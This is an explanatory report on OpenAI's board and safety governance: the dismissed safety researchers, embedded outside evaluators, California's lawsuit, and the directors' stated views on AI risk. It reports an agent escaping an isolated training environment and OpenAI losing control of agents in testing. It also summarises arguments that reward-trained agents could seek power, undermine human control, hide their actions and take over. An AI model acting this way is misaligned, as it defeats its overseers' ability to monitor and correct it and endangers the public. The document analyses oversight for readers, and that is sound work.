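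On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they were writing to these bodies because the bodies were responsible for overseeing safety, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking information about Astra to the news site The Information, and gave separate accounts of what each had done.

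Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on working with METR while the company was still writing them. In a social media post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and said she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it. The IT department did not remove it, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she said she reported within minutes.

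Balesni's account involves the board most directly. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can detect a model's bad intentions, for example by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. He said he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also mentioned rumours about a shared "board-level memo". They said no one at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they could not respond.

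OpenAI defended its decision the next day, saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. Wang agrees that she opened a message she should not have seen, so the dispute over her case is about her intent and whether OpenAI's response was proportionate. The other two cases depend more on what managers and directors had permitted. If Balesni discussed his work with board members, they could say whether they supported it and whether they knew what he was sharing. CBS News and Forlini reported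 replies from the company, but neither reply described a response by the SSC or the board.

The committee had reason to look into the matter even if every dismissal was justified. Safety staff can tell it about problems that senior managers have missed or played down, but are less likely to if they do not know what they are allowed to share. The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without reinstating anyone or weakening its protection of confidential information.

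### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The researchers also asked OpenAI to preserve the monitorability of its models and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, one of which was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or greatly reduce assessors' access.

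On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed.
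- Transluce has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer.

METR's inclusion shows that OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end that relationship. The fear of restricted access was better founded. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee with a concern about management.

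OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

The publication terms are stronger than the access terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot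 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain Apollo's working conditions essential to the agreement.

Apollo has already used it. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The SSC can require safeguards and has a strong interest in evidence that does not come from management, so it could ask the assessors what they were unable to examine and press the company to widen their access.

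### California sues the Foundation and the company

Bonta's investigation led to a lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, the same day OpenAI announced the four assessors. Bonta accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, attributes the Hugging Face break-in to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and says OpenAI failed to follow its own policies.

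Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If the incident figures are right, an important question for the board is how many incidents managers reported to the SSC.

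The two legal claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither is for breach of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, and the complaint's opening allegations treat the Foundation and the company together, without singling out the directors or the SSC. Still, the accusation about OpenAI's culture reflects on the board, because the Foundation exists partly to stop growth from taking priority over safety. If Bonta proves that growth took priority, he will also have shown that the safeguards he negotiated in 2025 were not enough.

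He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The order would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could let a judge decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, which is now largely up to the SSC.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable defence of what OpenAI did after July, but it does not address Bonta's main allegation that OpenAI knew its models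 were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight before the break-in.

### The directors in December 2026

Eight directors remained on the Foundation's board after Summers left, and Vélez, Vince and Christiano brought the total to 11. Nine of them also sit on the company's board. The SSC has five members, including two AI safety researchers, Kolter and Christiano. The other three, who still form a majority, sit on both boards. The table draws on the appointments that OpenAI and the Foundation have announced since 2024.

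| Foundation director | Joined the board | Role on the company's board | Role on the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Chair | None |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before the 2023 firing | Director | Member |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined March 2024 | Director | None |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Director | None |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Director | Member |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Director | Member |
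| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Observer | Chair |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Director | None |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Director | None |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Director | None |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Non-voting observer | Member |

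## What the directors have said about AI risk

OpenAI's directors have stressed very different dangers in public. This matters because a committee that can halt a release will use that power only against dangers its members take seriously. Summers spoke mostly about jobs and economic growth, and Kolter has described a broad range of safety problems. In the autumn of 2026, Altman and Christiano warned that people could lose control of AI altogether.

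### Summers on jobs, growth and government

Before he joined the board in November 2023, Summers said in a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that most earlier technological changes "came for working people doing relatively routine things". He predicted the same year that AI "is coming for the cognitive class" and could replace some white-collar workers. On 1 December, in his first week as a director, he said he stood by that prediction. Bloomberg (2023) reported that when an interviewer asked whether he had a plan for governing OpenAI safely, he replied, "I've been on the job two days".

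By March 2024 his predictions went beyond office work. He said AI offered the prospect of replacing "almost all forms of human labor" and that over a generation it could be the biggest event in economic history since the Industrial Revolution (Fortune, 2024). He did not expect this to happen quickly. He said tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, had spent years working on self-driving cars, and no driver had yet lost a job. In an interview with GZERO Media, he expected AI to have less impact over the next three years than many people feared, but more over the next 10 or 15. He thought AI would change the work of doctors, who diagnose people from large amounts of data, before that of nurses.

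Summers gave his fullest account of his views on AI in October 2024, when he was spending about a day a week on OpenAI. He told Joseph Walker, in the podcast episode *Larry Summers*, that AI might matter more than any earlier technology because it could improve itself, whereas "fire doesn't make more fire". He expected AI to take over between 25% and 75% of AI researchers' tasks within five years, and declined to be more precise.

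Summers doubted that AI would cause the explosive economic growth expected by many people who believe it will improve itself. He thought a marked acceleration was very possible, but found growth at ten times today's rate hard to imagine, because some activities, such as constructing a building, can be sped up only so much. He also argued that a fast-growing industry tends to shrink as a share of the economy. Candlemaking was a significant industry in the 19th century. Lighting improved by 8% to 10% a year for decades, but people wanted only so much of it, so it became very cheap and is now a minor industry. If AI follows the same pattern, slower activities will make up more and more of the economy and hold back its overall growth.

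Summers was just as unconvinced by very low forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu had predicted that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.6% over ten years. Summers objected that the estimate left out faster scientific progress and better decisions, which he thought could be among AI's main benefits.

Summers wanted strong government regulation to make AI safe to use but opposed halting its development, which he said would give up the field to potential adversaries of the United States, according to Benzinga's *Larry Summers Says Halting AI Would Be To 'Cede Field'*. He told Walker that nationalisation should not be the main policy response, since the government had controlled much of the Moon programme without nationalising it. He wanted officials to know what was going on and stay close to the main companies, but warned that committing to a single structure could be damaging if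 it was the wrong one. This is sensible advice about uncertainty, but it gives little idea of what a regulator should forbid.

Summers also worried less than Toner and McCauley about the profit motive. He said a public benefit corporation could have all the incentives for responsible stewardship that a nonprofit has. He also said commercial incentives could dominate nonprofits, as the history of nonprofit hospitals suggested. Statements he has made about AI risk since leaving the board in November 2025 are hard to find.

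### Taylor, Nakasone and D'Angelo

Taylor's statements as chair have been shorter and more general. When he welcomed Nakasone in June 2024, OpenAI quoted him as saying that AI could have huge positive effects on people's lives, but only "if these innovations are securely built and deployed". Two weeks earlier, he and Summers had agreed that AI needs effective regulation. In September 2025 Taylor told The Verge that AI would transform the economy but was also in a bubble, and that many people would lose a lot of money. That warning concerned the risk to investors. He did not say in any of these remarks how he would weigh a commercially important release against a safety concern.

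When he joined the board, Nakasone said he looked forward to helping make AGI "safe and beneficial to people around the world". The remark is too general to show whether he worries about loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

When the directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they denied that safety was the reason, so D'Angelo's vote to dismiss him is weak evidence of concern about AI risk. OpenAI's reasons for choosing Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince are better documented than those directors' opinions on AI risk.

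### Kolter's broad definition of safety

Kolter was sceptical of self-regulation before he joined OpenAI's board. In 2023, after he and his colleagues had got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes, he told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing". In August 2024, on his way to meet his fellow directors, he told the Post-Gazette that bigger systems would need "more and more automated ways to assess their safety", The Bradford Era reported. The two remarks are compatible, because an outside auditor can also use automated tests. The first also applies to Kolter's own committee, which is part of the organisation it oversees, and is a good argument for letting outside assessors into OpenAI.

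He set out his priorities in an interview with The Associated Press, published in November 2025. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told O'Brien. He named several kinds of risk:

- An AI agent might come across malicious text on the internet and accidentally leak data.
- Attackers might target a model's weights.
- A model might make malicious users much more capable of designing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.
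- Conversations with a model might damage people's mental health.

OpenAI had already been sued over the last of these, by a California couple whose teenage son killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT.

Kolter also said that very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated "the explosion of risks that are emerging right now". His list covers harms that a committee concerned only with catastrophe might miss, but its breadth is a burden for a small committee, which has to divide its time between chatbots that upset people and models that could help someone build a weapon. The list does not include an AI system that deliberately escapes human control, although he may have meant "existential concerns" to cover that.

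### Christiano's argument about loss of control

Christiano puts that danger at the centre. He published his reasoning on 9 September 2026, the day he joined the board, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months. Christiano's own forecast ranges from several months to several years.
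2. Each improvement in training would then produce more and better automated researchers, who could find further improvements. This feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.
3. If it is, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano believes the result would be superintelligence.
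4. Developers currently train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. This could lead an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that the danger is not just theoretical.
5. Rapid progress would make alignment harder and failure more costly. Without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and in that case "most people could die".

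The second step is probably the weakest part of the argument, and Christiano acknowledges that the evidence on it is very uncertain. Summers's point about bottlenecks is relevant but not decisive, because slow construction and limited demand for lighting would hold back the whole economy without necessarily holding back software research inside a data centre. Computing power is the more serious obstacle, and Summers himself thought access to advanced chips would be the main near-term constraint on AI.

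Christiano wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He believed this would take national and international coordination, but that developers could do a lot on their own by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

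In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these figures expressed his subjective beliefs and were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

Christiano's estimates were not stable. Two months later, he told a lecture audience in Toronto that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). He gave further estimates the following week in Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026). The table also includes figures from the lecture reported in Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026).

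| Date in 2026 | What Christiano estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
| 10 November | Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within one year | "maybe 20 percent" |
| 10 November | AI takeover if developers build AI as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
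| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year if development does not slow | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

Some of these figures measure different things. The 20% includes collateral damage, which could happen without a takeover, and the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down. The most comparable figures are the 4% in September and the roughly 10% on 16 November, which suggest that Christiano's estimate for the coming year had more than doubled. One reason he gave was that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long believed that AI would develop relatively gradually and that people would make it safe, so his alarm is a change of mind.

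Christiano made a more specific proposal in November. Speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, he argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. If a company raced ahead and then slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. Better security would take months, possibly six to 12. Christiano accepted that few people shared his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

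Wilkins objected that Christiano's actions undermine his warnings, since someone who believed them would not sit on the board of a company that might cause the catastrophe. But OpenAI would go on training models if he resigned, and the SSC would lose one of its two AI safety researchers. The objection would be stronger if he stayed for years and the committee never acted on his concerns. It is also uncertain how much the committee could do about this proposal. The terms California negotiated in 2025 expressly allow it to halt releases, but it is less clear that they would let it stop research on algorithms.

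### Altman on catastrophe and control

In May 2023, six months before the board fired him, Altman published an essay with Brockman and Sutskever on how to govern superintelligence. They wrote that such systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created" and that the public should decide their limits democratically, but that similar standards should not apply to much less powerful technology. The same month, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kolter reportedly did not sign it, which is weak evidence about his views because people have many reasons for not signing open letters.

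Altman returned to these themes after the Hugging Face break-in. In mid-September 2026 he said that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, but that "pacing" was not the same as stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). On 23 September he addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The two main dangers he named were losing control of the future to AI and concentrating AI's power in too few hands.

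Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. He called for common standards on testing and human oversight, and for rapid reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

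Two weeks earlier, a new member of Altman's board had put the risk over the next year at 4%. If Altman accepts anything close to that estimate, his standard should rule out much of what the industry is doing. He could reply that a strong safety case for each model would lower the risk. But OpenAI was still working out how to write such cases, and nobody can prove that the risk of catastrophe is zero. In practice, the effect of his standard depends on who decides whether a safety case is strong enough.

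In October, Altman said the world would have to accept some "bad things" that people do with AI, though not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He drew a similar distinction in 2023 between superintelligence and lesser systems.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

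They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". They also wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Perplexity could help decide when a company needs to produce evidence of safety, but it could not serve as that evidence because it does not measure whether a model hides its intentions.

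Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped an isolated training environment, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles those questions, the proposal is a statement of intent, and OpenAI's board cannot enforce it on anyone else.

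### Where the directors agree and differ

All the directors with a substantial public record want some outside check on AI companies. Summers and Taylor supported regulation, Kolter wanted outside auditing, and Altman and Christiano want international coordination. The directors' views are closer to the conclusion Toner and McCauley reached in 2024 than the dispute over Altman's firing might suggest.

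They disagree more about speed. Summers opposed a halt because it would help America's adversaries. Christiano worries about the same adversaries but draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks rapid progress with weak security gives them more to steal. Their disagreement depends partly on how useful stolen secrets are. Summers pointed out that American manufacturers in the 19th century struggled to copy British textile factories even with the blueprints, because making a factory work took knowledge that was not on paper. Stolen AI weights are already a working model, so the comparison is less reassuring for AI.

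Altman accepts that OpenAI may have to slow down alone, but he also wants rules that bind its competitors. Christiano would like algorithm research to stop now. He told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

When Summers left in November 2025, the board lost its most prominent voice on jobs and economic growth. Christiano, who joined ten months later, speaks mainly about loss of control. The technology also changed over this period. Altman's warnings go back to 2023 and grew more urgent after the Hugging Face break-in, so they should not be credited to Christiano. Christiano said in September that the rest of the SSC, the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking these issues seriously.

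That does not mean they share his estimates or would support a pause. If the SSC decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the vote of D'Angelo, Seligman or Nakasone to stop a release. The public knows far less about what those three consider too dangerous.
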